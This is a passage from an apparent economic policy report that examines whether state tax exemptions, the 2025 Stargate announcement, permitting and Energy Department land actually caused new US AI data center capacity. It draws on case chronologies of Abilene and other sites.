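Data center representatives interviewed by JLARC ranked incentives among their top four location factors, alongside infrastructure and utility costs, skilled labor and a business-friendly government. All of them said the exemption was instrumental in choosing between sites with similar development and operating costs. Industry experts and observers asked by George Mason University (2022) believed that many developers would stop considering Virginia if it dropped the exemption. They also reported that some developers were already worried about the exemption's 2035 expiry date because they plan investments as far as 20 years ahead.

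Companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars from an exemption have a reason to overstate its importance, and one answer in Virginia suggests that they did. Representatives also described a change to the state's corporate income tax formula as instrumental in attracting large investments. Only companies investing at least $150 million could use the new formula, none had yet done so, and JLARC expected it to cost the state $1.2 million in revenue over seven years. Such a small saving is unlikely to have decided where anyone put a data center.

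Interviews are more convincing as evidence of the order in which companies make decisions. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditors, reports that companies first rule out regions prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes. They then look at roads, fiber and, above all, the price and availability of electricity. They usually consider incentives only at the end, once they have a short list. People in the industry said that an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that lacking one could "kill the deal". This fits the Virginia answers, since a tax break can easily decide between two good sites even if it could never make a bad site acceptable.

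Tax breaks also matter more to some builders than to others. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, found that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, which large cloud and AI companies build for their own use, and 62 percent in counties with colocation data centers, whose owners rent space to tenants. They conclude that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale sites go. However, their study measures how data centers affect local jobs and does not test what happens when a state changes its tax law. The 2 percent also looks low compared with Louisiana's exemption, which is worth about 6.5 percent of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity on Epoch AI's figures.

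### Georgia's revision from 90 percent to 30

The University of Georgia evaluation that TIME contrasted with Bartik's range took its 90 percent figure from Virginia. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Hardee, Hill and Shepherd 2022) studied Georgia's 2018 exemption when too few companies had used it for the state to release tax data, so it relied on press releases, websites, directories and interviews. Its central assumption for the but-for share was an upper limit that Virginia's evaluators had read off a scale, although Georgia's exemption was newer and in a different market.

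Three years later the same institute had records on 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it. It also had a commercial dataset from the firm Aterio covering sites in all 50 states. Justice and Shepherd used these to run a fixed-effects regression and estimated that the exemption accounted for 30 percent of Georgia's data center activity. They do not print their equation, but such a regression usually has the form

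employment in place i in year t = aᵢ + b × exemption + c × controls + error

The term aᵢ accounts for everything about a place that stays constant, such as its climate or its distance from the coast. The controls cover things that change over time, in this case electricity rates, labor availability, and wages in data processing and web hosting. The coefficient b is the extra employment associated with an exemption, after allowing for the other terms. If a state has 1,000 data center workers and the regression implies that it would have 700 without the exemption, the but-for share is 30 percent.

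This is much better evidence than a borrowed number, but the regression can't account for changes over time that its controls leave out. Atlanta was becoming a major data center cluster in the years after Georgia passed the exemption, as builders trained construction crews and set up supply chains. Justice and Shepherd describe this momentum. If it began at about the same time as the exemption, the estimated effect of the exemption may include some of its influence. Exemptions in rival states also cause the interference problem that Mealli and Viviens described, because a campus that Georgia wins may be one that a comparison state lost. The study gives no coefficients or margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the data would also fit an estimate of 10 percent or 50 percent.

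The outcome variable is even less closely related to compute. No national count of data center workers by site exists, so the researchers estimated jobs by multiplying each building's floor area by the number of employees per thousand square feet in Georgia's tax applications. The outcome is therefore floor area expressed as jobs, and a hall full of AI servers counts the same as a half-empty hall of the same size.

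That matters if exemptions influence decisions to build some kinds of data center more than others. In an invented example, half of a state's floor area is colocation with a but-for share of 50 percent, and the other half is hyperscale with a share of 10 percent. The average by floor area is 30 percent. If the hyperscale halls hold four times as much computing power per square foot, the average by computing power is 18 percent. Bahar and Wright's figures on the size of incentives suggest that the average by floor area would also be too high in reality.

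Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia gave up $474.2 million of state tax in 2025. At the state rate of 4 percent, that implies about $11.9 billion of exempt purchases. If companies had spent all of that on AI servers and networks, at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, they would have equipped about 0.46 gigawatts. If the 30 percent figure is right, the exemption caused about 0.14 gigawatts of this. The real amount is probably lower, because the purchases include building materials and equipment for ordinary cloud services.

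On these assumptions, Georgia gave up about $3.5 billion of state tax for each extra gigawatt. Without the tax break, however, the companies would have built 30 percent of the capacity elsewhere and paid Georgia no tax on it, so the true loss is about $2.4 billion per extra gigawatt. The researchers apply the same caveat to their own totals, because the revenue a state really forgoes depends on the but-for share, which nobody knows for certain. By their reading, the activist group Good Jobs First implicitly assumes a share of zero when it adds up states' lost revenue, which has no better support than a share of 90 percent.

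State officials then confused the gross and net figures. The first summary by the state auditor's office credited the exemption with all data center jobs in Georgia, 28,350 in construction and 5,471 in operations. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), as revised in January 2026, gives 8,505 and 1,641, exactly 30 percent of the original numbers. The revision did not change the 30 percent share attributed to the exemption. GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026) notes that the office gave no explanation with the correction. The office's staff later told WSB-TV (2026) that they had made a calculation error while writing the summary.

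### Refurbished buildings and replacement servers

Washington has separate tax exemptions for rural and urban data centers. *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) examined the urban exemption, which covers King, Pierce and Snohomish counties. Four data center owners and six tenants saved an estimated $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026. The state's legislative auditors found no new buildings, because all ten used the exemption to refurbish existing data centers. The auditors recommended that legislators let the exemption expire.

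The audit shows that the exemption did not draw new data centers to those three counties. It is much weaker evidence about compute, because a refurbished hall may hold many more chips than before. If the combined sales tax rate was about 10 percent, the savings imply roughly $420 million of equipment, enough for about 16 megawatts at Epoch AI's price for AI hardware. A count of new buildings doesn't show whether the owners would have bought that equipment without the exemption.

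The result may not apply to the rest of the state either. Central Washington has cheap electricity and its own exemption, so a company that wanted to build in Washington had good reason to avoid the Seattle area. ProPublica reports that critics doubt the industry needed a tax break to settle there, and that state committees had audited the program only once. Legislators have since narrowed the exemptions. *House Bill Report ESSB 6231* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) describes a bill that ends new refurbishment certificates for rural data centers after July 1, 2026. Whitaker and colleagues report that the urban exemption now covers only new construction, not replacement servers.

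A second Georgia evaluation looks more directly at whether a tax break changes purchases. It covers the state's exemption for computer equipment, which is open to technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on it. In 2025, 17 businesses qualified. Tagami (2026), in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*, reports that University of Georgia researchers think the companies would probably buy the equipment anyway. Many are established businesses that must regularly replace and upgrade their machines, so ending the exemption "would not necessarily result in a substantial reduction in equipment purchases". The researchers estimate that each dollar of tax the state gives up adds at most 47 cents to its economy, partly because about 82 percent of the benefit goes to goods from out of state.

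Data centers replace their equipment every three to five years, and many existing sites add compute this way. A company with a full building, a power contract and paying customers will rarely leave because its next set of servers costs 4 percent more, so the but-for share is probably much lower for replacements than for new campuses. When an exemption covers both, much of the tax revenue the state gives up is on the purchases that the exemption is least likely to affect.

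The equipment study also shows that Georgia's equipment and data center exemptions overlap. Data centers may use either but generally prefer the one made for them. Tagami says the data center exemption expires in 2031, though Justice and Shepherd give 2033. If it lapsed in 2031 and legislators kept the equipment exemption, the researchers expect data centers to switch, raising purchases under the latter from $4.5 billion in 2031 to $28.2 billion in 2032. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget likewise calls the equipment exemption a "critical factor" in estimating how changes to the data center exemption would affect revenue. Applying the 30 percent share to the data center exemption alone may therefore overstate what Georgia would lose without it.

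### The missing study of adoptions and repeals

Because states adopted their exemptions in different years, economists should be able to compare data center capacity in early adopters with capacity in states that had not yet acted, but they do not appear to have published such a study. The closest recent papers examine how data centers affect the places where they are built. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds lasting gains in employment and in the number of businesses, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. These results can help a county decide whether it wants a data center, but they don't show whether a tax break would attract one.

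Bahar and Wright compare places with completed data centers to the places where companies had announced 52 projects that they later canceled. This comparison is useful because counties that got data centers were already growing faster than others. A study of exemptions could use the same approach, and could also examine whether companies cancel fewer projects in states with exemptions and whether canceled projects reappear in a neighboring state.

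Recent changes in the law offer other tests. In August 2025, Florida limited its exemption to data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing load, according to Justice and Shepherd. If tax relief matters, companies should now plan fewer sites just below 100 megawatts and more just above. Some of those larger sites would add computing capacity, but others would combine two smaller projects to qualify. Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) reported that by June 2026 about two dozen of the 38 states with incentives were considering rolling them back. Repeals would let researchers see how companies respond to losing an exemption. But if a state repeals one because voters oppose data centers, building there may well become harder for other reasons too.

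### From one state to the whole country

The table shows an invented case in which two identical states compete for 10 campuses that companies will build in one or the other. An exemption moves two of the campuses across the border.

| Who has an exemption | Campuses in state A | Campuses in state B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Both states | 5 | 5 | 10 |

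When both states have an exemption, A would drop from five campuses to three if it repealed its own. An evaluator in A could correctly report a but-for share of 40 percent, as could an evaluator in B. But if both states repealed their exemptions, each would keep its five campuses. The two exemptions therefore add no construction nationally, even though either state would lose campuses by repealing alone.

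Apple's 2009 search for a data center site went much the same way. Justice and Shepherd recount that when Apple appeared to favor Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break estimated to save the company $300 million over three decades. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia responded by passing a broader exemption.

The institute's work in Minnesota also suggests that exemptions mostly move projects between states. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimate that Minnesota's exemption accounted for 50 percent of data center construction in 2013 but only 24 percent in 2024, and they attribute the decline to competition from other states. Such competition would matter little if exemptions worked mainly by making unprofitable projects profitable. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers designed their model to allow for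 such competition. In their tables, they also attribute no new construction to the exemption from 2022 to 2024, so the 24 percent represents very little building.

Virginia's data center representatives said that incentives had become more important as more states offered them. That seems to contradict this, but both views can be right. In the two-state example, A gains no advantage over B once both have an exemption, so a regression comparing the two would show little effect. But A would still lose two campuses if it repealed its exemption while B kept its own. Minnesota's 24 percent may therefore understate what the state would lose if it were the only one to repeal its exemption, and overstate what the country would lose if every state repealed at once.

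We can convert a state's share to a national one by multiplying it by the chance that a project tipped by the tax break would not otherwise have been built in the country. Georgia's 30 percent becomes a national share of 1.5 percent if that chance is 5 percent, or 6 percent if it is 20 percent. The lower estimate seems more accurate for large AI companies, because they choose from a short list of workable sites and all of Georgia's closest neighbors offer some kind of data center tax break.

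### If building becomes cheaper everywhere

Defenders of exemptions can reply that the tax breaks together make data centers cheaper across most of the country, and that companies generally buy more when prices fall. The Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* argues that sales tax on purchases between businesses penalizes capital investment, and that economists broadly support exempting business machinery and equipment. The National Taxpayers Union adds that states long exempted manufacturing equipment, but their legal definitions did not clearly cover servers. On this view, taxing servers would reduce investment that the states never meant to discourage.

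The argument is sound in principle, but its importance depends on how strongly companies respond to cost. On Epoch AI's figures, if every state with an exemption repealed it and companies paid an average sales tax of 7 percent on servers and networks, the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt would rise by $1.8 billion, or 4.8 percent. For Georgia to lose 30 percent of its capacity over a cost increase of that size, companies would have to cut construction there by about 6 percent for every 1 percent of extra cost. A response that strong is believable in one state, because companies can build the same campus in Tennessee, but much less believable for the whole country, where the alternative is usually to build less.

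The national effect also depends on suppliers. Let d be the percentage by which builders reduce their purchases when the cost rises by 1 percent, and let s be the percentage by which suppliers expand when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. If a tax adds t percent to the cost, capacity falls by approximately

t × d × s ÷ (d + s)

This table gives the percentage of new US capacity that companies would not build if all the exemptions disappeared and costs rose by 4.8 percent. The values of d and s are assumptions, because nobody appears to have published estimates of them for AI data centers.

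| Builders' response (d) | Supply fixed (s = 0) | s = 0.2 | s = 1 | Supply unlimited at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

A company with a fixed budget has a d of 1, because it spends the same amount whatever a gigawatt costs. If chip factories are sold out, s is close to zero, so the exemptions mostly let builders bid more for the same chips, and the benefit goes to chipmakers and other suppliers. If s is 0.2 and a country adds 10 gigawatts a year, all the state exemptions together would cause about 70 to 90 megawatts of that.

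The response should be larger over several years, since high prices encourage suppliers to build more factories and power plants. It should also be larger for the United States than for the world, because American builders can outbid foreign ones for chips that already exist. A long-run increase of 2 to 5 percent in US capacity is therefore plausible, but part of it would be compute that other countries lost. Smaller builders might respond more strongly than the largest companies, since a 5 percent saving can determine whether a lender will finance them.

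## Project chronologies: what was already under way when government acted

Evaluations of state tax breaks average over many buildings, so they can't show what happened at any one of them. A project chronology dates each step at a single site, including the government act, so that we can ask whether the builder could have taken each later step without that act.

Some steps a builder takes before government acts are better evidence than others of whether the project would have gone ahead without help. A builder can drop an option on land at little cost, but a builder with a construction loan and a tenant on a long lease will almost certainly finish.

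### Abilene before the White House event

On January 21, 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers over four years. BGR's *New $500 Billion Stargate Initiative Is Basically The Manhattan Project For AI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying at the event, "I think if it were a different president, it might not have been possible." Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the project "was started well before the Trump administration" and that the event was mostly about branding.

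The project's first site is in Abilene, Texas, where the energy company Lancium owns the land and the developer Crusoe builds the data centers. The site's history before the event is well documented.

- Land. The city and county approved an 800-acre Lancium campus in December 2021, as announced in Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). Lancium planned to start at 200 megawatts, with room for more than a gigawatt, and expected bitcoin miners among its customers.
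- Power. The contractor behind Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development* began a 200-megawatt substation in May 2022 and expanded it in late 2024.
- Design and groundbreaking. The builders started designing the first two data centers in March 2024, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* show land clearing by May 31. The state's filing for the first building, Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), gives a start date of June 1 and describes the project as privately funded and on private land.
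- Local terms. On June 18, 2024, Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced that local governments had amended their agreements with Lancium to allow for a larger development.
- Air permits. During 2024 the developers got state permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, as reported in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*.
- Tenant and money. In October 2024 Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the two buildings, which a large company had already leased in full for the long term.

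By the time Trump spoke, the first two buildings already had land, power, permits, a tenant and funding, and had been under construction for seven months, so the White House event did not cause any of that. Together the buildings hold 206 megawatts of computing equipment.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told the audience that ten buildings were under construction. At most two of them were in Abilene, and construction of that site's other six buildings did not begin until March. A researcher who used the speeches to set the starting point would greatly overstate the builders' progress.

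### The six buildings that came after

The other six buildings hold 618 megawatts, three quarters of the campus. The state filing for the third building (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page*, 2025) was registered on February 13, 2025, only 23 days after the White House event. Based on the filings alone, that event appears to be the reason for these six buildings.

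But filings come later than decisions. The first building's filing reached the state seven weeks after construction started. In July 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced plans to expand on a 1.2-gigawatt campus. ENR reports that Crusoe asked its contractors to go from two buildings to eight "six months into the project". That would be September 2024 if counted from the first design meeting, or December if counted from groundbreaking, and both dates are before the event.

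The project still needed grid approval, local approval and the start of construction. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a presentation filed with Texas regulators on March 5, described all 1,200 megawatts as fully approved by the local utility and the state grid operator. Lancium had been planning for a gigawatt since 2021, so it probably requested approval before the event. On March 18, Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced that the city and county had agreed to up to eight buildings, and Crusoe (2025) announced that construction of the six buildings had begun.

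The White House could have mattered most in the last step, financing. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), the second phase of funding closed in a $15 billion venture, with construction loans arranged by JPMorgan Chase, which had also arranged the loan for the first phase. A long-term tenant had again leased everything, so the lender had little need for a president's endorsement.

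OpenAI was also going to use the site before Stargate was announced. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle originally planned to lease the first buildings and sublet them to Microsoft, which would run them for OpenAI. If OpenAI had dropped out, Oracle might have found another customer. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) reports that Oracle was discussing the complex with Elon Musk before Altman became involved.

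A reasonable guess is that the six buildings had a 5 to 10 percent chance of failing without the event. That makes the event's expected effect about 30 to 60 megawatts, out of 824. The guess doesn't include the significant tax breaks that the city and county also gave Abilene's developers. The evidence on those belongs in the discussion of state exemptions.

The event might instead have sped up construction. Epoch AI's dates for each building give a rough test.

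| Buildings | Work began | Running | Total IT power by then (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 103 |
| 2 | May 2024 | December 2025 | 206 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2025 | May 2026 | 412 |
| 5 and 6 | March 2025 | September 2026 | 618 |
| 7 and 8 | March 2025 | November 2026 | 824 |

The two buildings that Crusoe started before the event took 16 and 19 months. The six it started afterwards took 14 to 20 months, although the crews already had experience from the first two. Building six at once may have hidden some improvement, but there is no sign of a large federal speed-up. Both phases also ran late. Crusoe had expected the first tenants in the first half of 2025 and the whole campus by mid-2026.

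Several of the dates when buildings started running are estimates and can change. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that four buildings were operating. Oracle then wrote that 200 megawatts, or two buildings, were running, and Epoch AI moved its start date for the other two to May.

### Six more sites

Builders started all six of Stargate's other American sites after the White House event. The table uses Epoch AI's figures from April 2026, when none of the six was running. Capacity is total facility power.

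| Site | Planned gigawatts | Construction began | Owner of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Third quarter 2025 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Third quarter 2025 | SoftBank | On-site, type unknown |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Oracle | Grid |
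| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Fourth quarter 2025 | SoftBank | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | First quarter 2026 | Oracle | Grid |

Together they come to about 8.4 gigawatts, seven times the size of Abilene. The event's effect on compute depends almost entirely on how much of this capacity it caused.

The corporate structure is evidence against a large government effect. The companies announced a joint venture at the White House, with SoftBank raising the money. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that OpenAI and Oracle planned a further 4.5 gigawatts, apparently outside that venture and without SoftBank, though OpenAI also calls those data centers Stargate sites. Oracle is due to own the chips at four of the six sites, which account for 6.9 of the 8.4 gigawatts. Government action is more likely to have affected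 the two SoftBank sites, but they are small, and Altman was already in frequent talks with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son by mid-2024.

The early plans were also a poor guide to the eventual sites. In May 2025, Ghaffary and colleagues reported that OpenAI was looking at Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and that Crusoe hoped to bring a site in Amarillo, Texas, into Stargate. Of these, only Wisconsin appears in the table. The companies seem to have kept searching for land and power in the ordinary way. In August 2026, 19 months after the event, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy subsidiary (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Many other things could have influenced the decision in that time.

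Events next to the Abilene campus suggest that one sponsor can easily replace another. OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand there by about 900 megawatts, and workers began clearing the land in November 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped the expansion and put the capacity elsewhere. By the end of that month, Fortune (2026) had reported on Microsoft's plans for the same land. Nvidia and Meta had also shown interest, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, which projects 672 megawatts of IT power there by late 2027. Demand is so strong that a site with power can usually find another tenant if one leaves, and Stargate's tenants can usually go elsewhere.

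If the event brought all six sites forward by even one month, it added 0.7 gigawatt-years, about as much as running the whole Abilene campus for seven months. Construction dates alone can't rule out such an acceleration. It would be better to check when each developer secured its land, ordered its turbines and signed its utility contract. If most of those dates fall in 2024, the event could have had little effect on the sites.

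Researchers also have to choose the right starting date. Vantage held the groundbreaking ceremony for its Shackelford County site in December 2025, according to Construction Owners' *Vantage Breaks Ground on 1.4GW Texas Data Center Campus* (2025), but Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the third quarter. If researchers used the ceremony date, an official who offered help in October would appear to have acted before work began, even though it was already under way by Epoch AI's date.

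### What bringing people together can change

Besides reassuring lenders, a public launch may lead utilities to prioritize a project and make state officials afraid of being blamed for losing it. Scientific American reported that Trump also promised to help "a lot" through emergency declarations and to make it easy for the companies to produce electricity.

The funding came slowly. RTÉ reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had committed $100 billion for immediate deployment. Ghaffary and colleagues later put the partners' starting contributions at $52 billion, with $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank and $7 billion each from Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Four months after the announcement, SoftBank had talked to dozens of lenders and investors about future sites but had not secured a deal. Bloomberg reported that turbulent markets had slowed some of the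 talks, though SoftBank disputed this. Trump's tariffs were also threatening to raise the price of steel, aluminum and chips, so the same government may have made the projects harder to finance.

The launch did make the project look official. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025), a notice from Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on the Abilene deal, calls Stargate a "federal government initiative", although the money is private. If lenders saw it that way, they may have expected federal help if the project got into trouble. In that case, interest rates on Stargate loans should be lower than on loans for other data centers with equally good tenants.

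Clearer evidence shows that companies used the event to lobby officials. In a March 2025 presentation, Lancium cited the White House announcement to argue for a network of very high-voltage power lines in the Texas Panhandle. It warned that Texas could lose more than $500 billion of investment if the state did not quickly offer certainty about power. The lines would cost an estimated $8.7 billion and could serve 24 gigawatts of new data centers around 2030. To credit the event with any of that capacity, a researcher would have to show that regulators approved lines they would otherwise have rejected or delayed. Even then, the compute would arrive too late to affect the sites now under construction.

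Abilene's officials also heard from other towns that wanted a data center. Those towns' offers may have helped OpenAI find land sooner, but they may equally have let it demand larger tax breaks.

Economists often use share prices to measure the effect of an announcement like this one. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and treat the rest of the day's change as the effect of the news:

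abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b come from the months before the event. If the stock of a company worth $400 billion rises 6 percent on a day when the formula predicts 1 percent, the news was worth about $20 billion to its shareholders.

A study of how share prices reacted to the Stargate announcement would reveal little about compute, and nobody appears to have published one. OpenAI, Crusoe and Lancium had no public shares at the time, which leaves mainly Oracle and SoftBank. Investors also learned about the companies' private plans and the president's support in the same hour, so no formula can separate the effects of the two. Share prices also follow profits rather than computing capacity. If Oracle won business that Microsoft would otherwise have had, its shares should rise even if nobody installs an extra chip. A surprise government decision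 with no accompanying corporate announcement would be a much better test.

### Permits on private land

Altman praised the administration for its focus on permits, and in May 2025 he asked Congress to speed them up for data centers. But most of the permits a data center on private land needs come from state and local governments. A town or county handles zoning and building inspections and may have to annex the land, as Abilene did. The federal government becomes directly involved if, for example, a builder wants to fill wetlands, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. A full federal environmental review is normally required only when a federal agency has a decision to make.

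States issue air pollution permits under federal law. Any site with gas turbines or many diesel generators needs one, and how long it takes to get depends heavily on the type of permit.

Minor permits can be very quick. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) describes a company that applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, with 519 megawatts of capacity, at a data center near San Antonio. The Texas environmental agency approved them 22 days later, on January 14. A major permit takes much longer because it requires environmental studies, public comment and the best available pollution controls. The Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide once an application is complete. Local approvals vary too much for a typical figure to be useful. They can take weeks in a county that wants the project, but opponents can delay one for years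 or stop it.

Data center developers in Texas have often avoided the slower permit review. Floodlight found at least 38 data centers in the state that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. For more than half of them, developers estimated nitrogen oxide emissions just under the level that would have triggered a fuller review. One site near San Antonio got permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, where the limit was 100.

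In 2024, Crusoe got minor permits for its first 10 turbines at Abilene. A year later, it applied for a major permit for 41 more. Former regulators told Floodlight the state should have required a major permit from the start. The Texas agency replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

If the critics are right, the state gave Crusoe valuable help. As an upper bound, if a major permit would have delayed the first two buildings by a full year, the shortcut added 0.2 gigawatt-years. But Epoch AI considers the 200-megawatt substation sufficient for both buildings, and Crusoe says the turbines are only for backup. If the tenant would have accepted less backup for a while, the delay could have been much shorter or even zero. Still, a lenient permit office could speed up Abilene more directly than the White House could.

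### When building runs ahead of permits

xAI, Musk's AI company, went further in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened its first data center there in 2024 and ran gas turbines without an air permit. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after xAI had begun training models at the site. The permit therefore cannot have determined when the site opened. What helped xAI was that nobody made it wait.

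If the county had enforced the permit requirement from the start, xAI might have waited for the permit, which could have delayed the part of the site that depended on turbines by up to a year. It might instead have waited for more grid power or rented computers elsewhere.

The Texas Tribune reports that companies bringing their own power, a once novel approach associated with Musk's sites in Tennessee and Mississippi, has become mainstream. Epoch AI lists a later Memphis site, Colossus 2, as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Musk had considered Abilene before he chose Memphis, so the turbines may have brought compute to Tennessee that would otherwise have gone to Texas.

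### Permits or power

At Abilene, neither permits nor grid power seems to have set the final completion date. Mortenson began building the campus's second substation, which supplies a gigawatt, in the spring of 2025 and had it fully energized by March 10, 2026, before any of the last six buildings was running. The buildings then took another two to eight months to finish and fill with chips.

Power was nearly the limiting factor. Three of the five main transformers were temporary because the permanent ones were late, and Mortenson did not expect to finish replacing them until October 2026. Without the temporary transformers or another source of power, the fifth and sixth buildings might have opened about a month later. The seventh and eighth would not have been ready any sooner either way. A contractor solved the problem, and no government help with it appears in the public accounts.

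Abilene was unusual in having a substation two years before the AI company arrived, because Lancium had been planning for bitcoin miners. Oracle and Crusoe presumably chose the site partly for that reason. Lancium told Texas regulators that customers will go elsewhere if they can't get gigawatts of power on time. According to Epoch AI, builders in Shackelford and Doña Ana counties chose on-site gas, at higher cost, to avoid long waits for a grid connection. The air permit matters more at such sites because the power depends on it.

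Approvals in Texas don't look scarce, either. Regulators allowed Fermi America to install 93 turbines with more than 5 gigawatts of capacity near Amarillo, according to E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play*. That is over four times Abilene's full load. Floodlight cites a count of more than 80 gigawatts of gas plants in development in Texas, with about half of that capacity reserved for data centers. Developers will not build all of these plants, and most of those that fail will probably fail for lack of turbines, tenants or money.

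Federal fast-track programs have fewer approvals to speed up on private land. No AI data center there appears to have documented how many months such a program saved. A credible claim would need the application and decision dates, the usual time for the same permit, and evidence that construction was waiting for it. If a permit arrives six months early but the transformers are still a year away, the site opens no sooner.

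Texas may soon show what happens when government restricts building instead of helping it. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reports a new moratorium on data center approvals in the state, with nearly $90 billion of projects already under construction. If approvals control the pace of building, new starts should fall sharply while those projects continue. Researchers would then have to check how many of the projects not started in Texas went to Oklahoma or New Mexico instead.

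### Two mistakes in reading the dates

A project can still be abandoned after work has started. OpenAI and Oracle withdrew from the land next to the Abilene campus months after clearing began there. Another company took over, but a site with a worse power supply might have stayed empty. At the main campus, the first two buildings were secure by January 2025, while the other six had only plans and a request to the contractors. The event's effect is zero if all eight buildings are treated as certain, but could be as high as 618 megawatts if only the first two are. The estimate of 30 to 60 megawatts depends on evidence about tenants, lenders and grid approvals, and a different reading of that evidence could easily double it.

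It is also a mistake to credit a government act with everything that came after it. All six of the later sites began after the White House event, but they also began after a private agreement that had at least as much to do with them. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the two companies revised their contract to let OpenAI buy computing from others, subject to Microsoft's right of first refusal. Without that change, OpenAI could not freely have signed up for gigawatts of Oracle's capacity. The White House event took place in the same month, so construction dates cannot be used to separate the effects of the two.

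## Government sites compared with private sites

Comparing government sites with private sites of similar size and age might show how long builders would have taken without help, if researchers can find good matches. A chronology of one project can't show this. The US Department of Energy has been offering developers its own land since 2025, mostly at old nuclear complexes, so researchers now have a record to compare with private projects.

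### The Energy Department's sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites as suited to rapid data center construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It then picked four to offer to developers (Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina) and asked for proposals that autumn. It chose developers for Paducah and Savannah River in July 2026, 15 months after publishing the list. The largest project is at Portsmouth in Ohio, which was not one of the four. The department announced it in March 2026 in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

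The table gives the latest public position of each site, in most cases from July or August 2026.

| Site | Developer | Data center | Power | Stage | Expected opening | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | 10 GW | Existing grid at first, then at least 9.2 GW of new gas | Permits pending, construction planned for October 2026 | First 0.8 GW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | OpenAI, for about 8 GW of computing |
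| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of new gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partners chosen, state approval of the power contract pending | Complete in 2031 or 2032 | None named |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later | Lease under negotiation | No date given | None named |
| Idaho | None named | Not known | Not known | Offered to developers in 2025 | No date given | None named |
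| Oak Ridge | None | None | None | Department is turning down the proposals for now | None | None |

Private companies will pay for the Paducah campus, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) values at more than $100 billion. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) puts its computing capacity at 1.2 gigawatts and its completion in 2032, while the department puts completion in 2031. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that much computing would cost about $46 billion. The rest of the announced sum probably covers the power plant and perhaps later generations of chips.

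Savannah River is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, has so far only chosen the engineering contractor Amentum for lease negotiations. Idaho seems to be further behind, since ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes projects at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River but none in Idaho.

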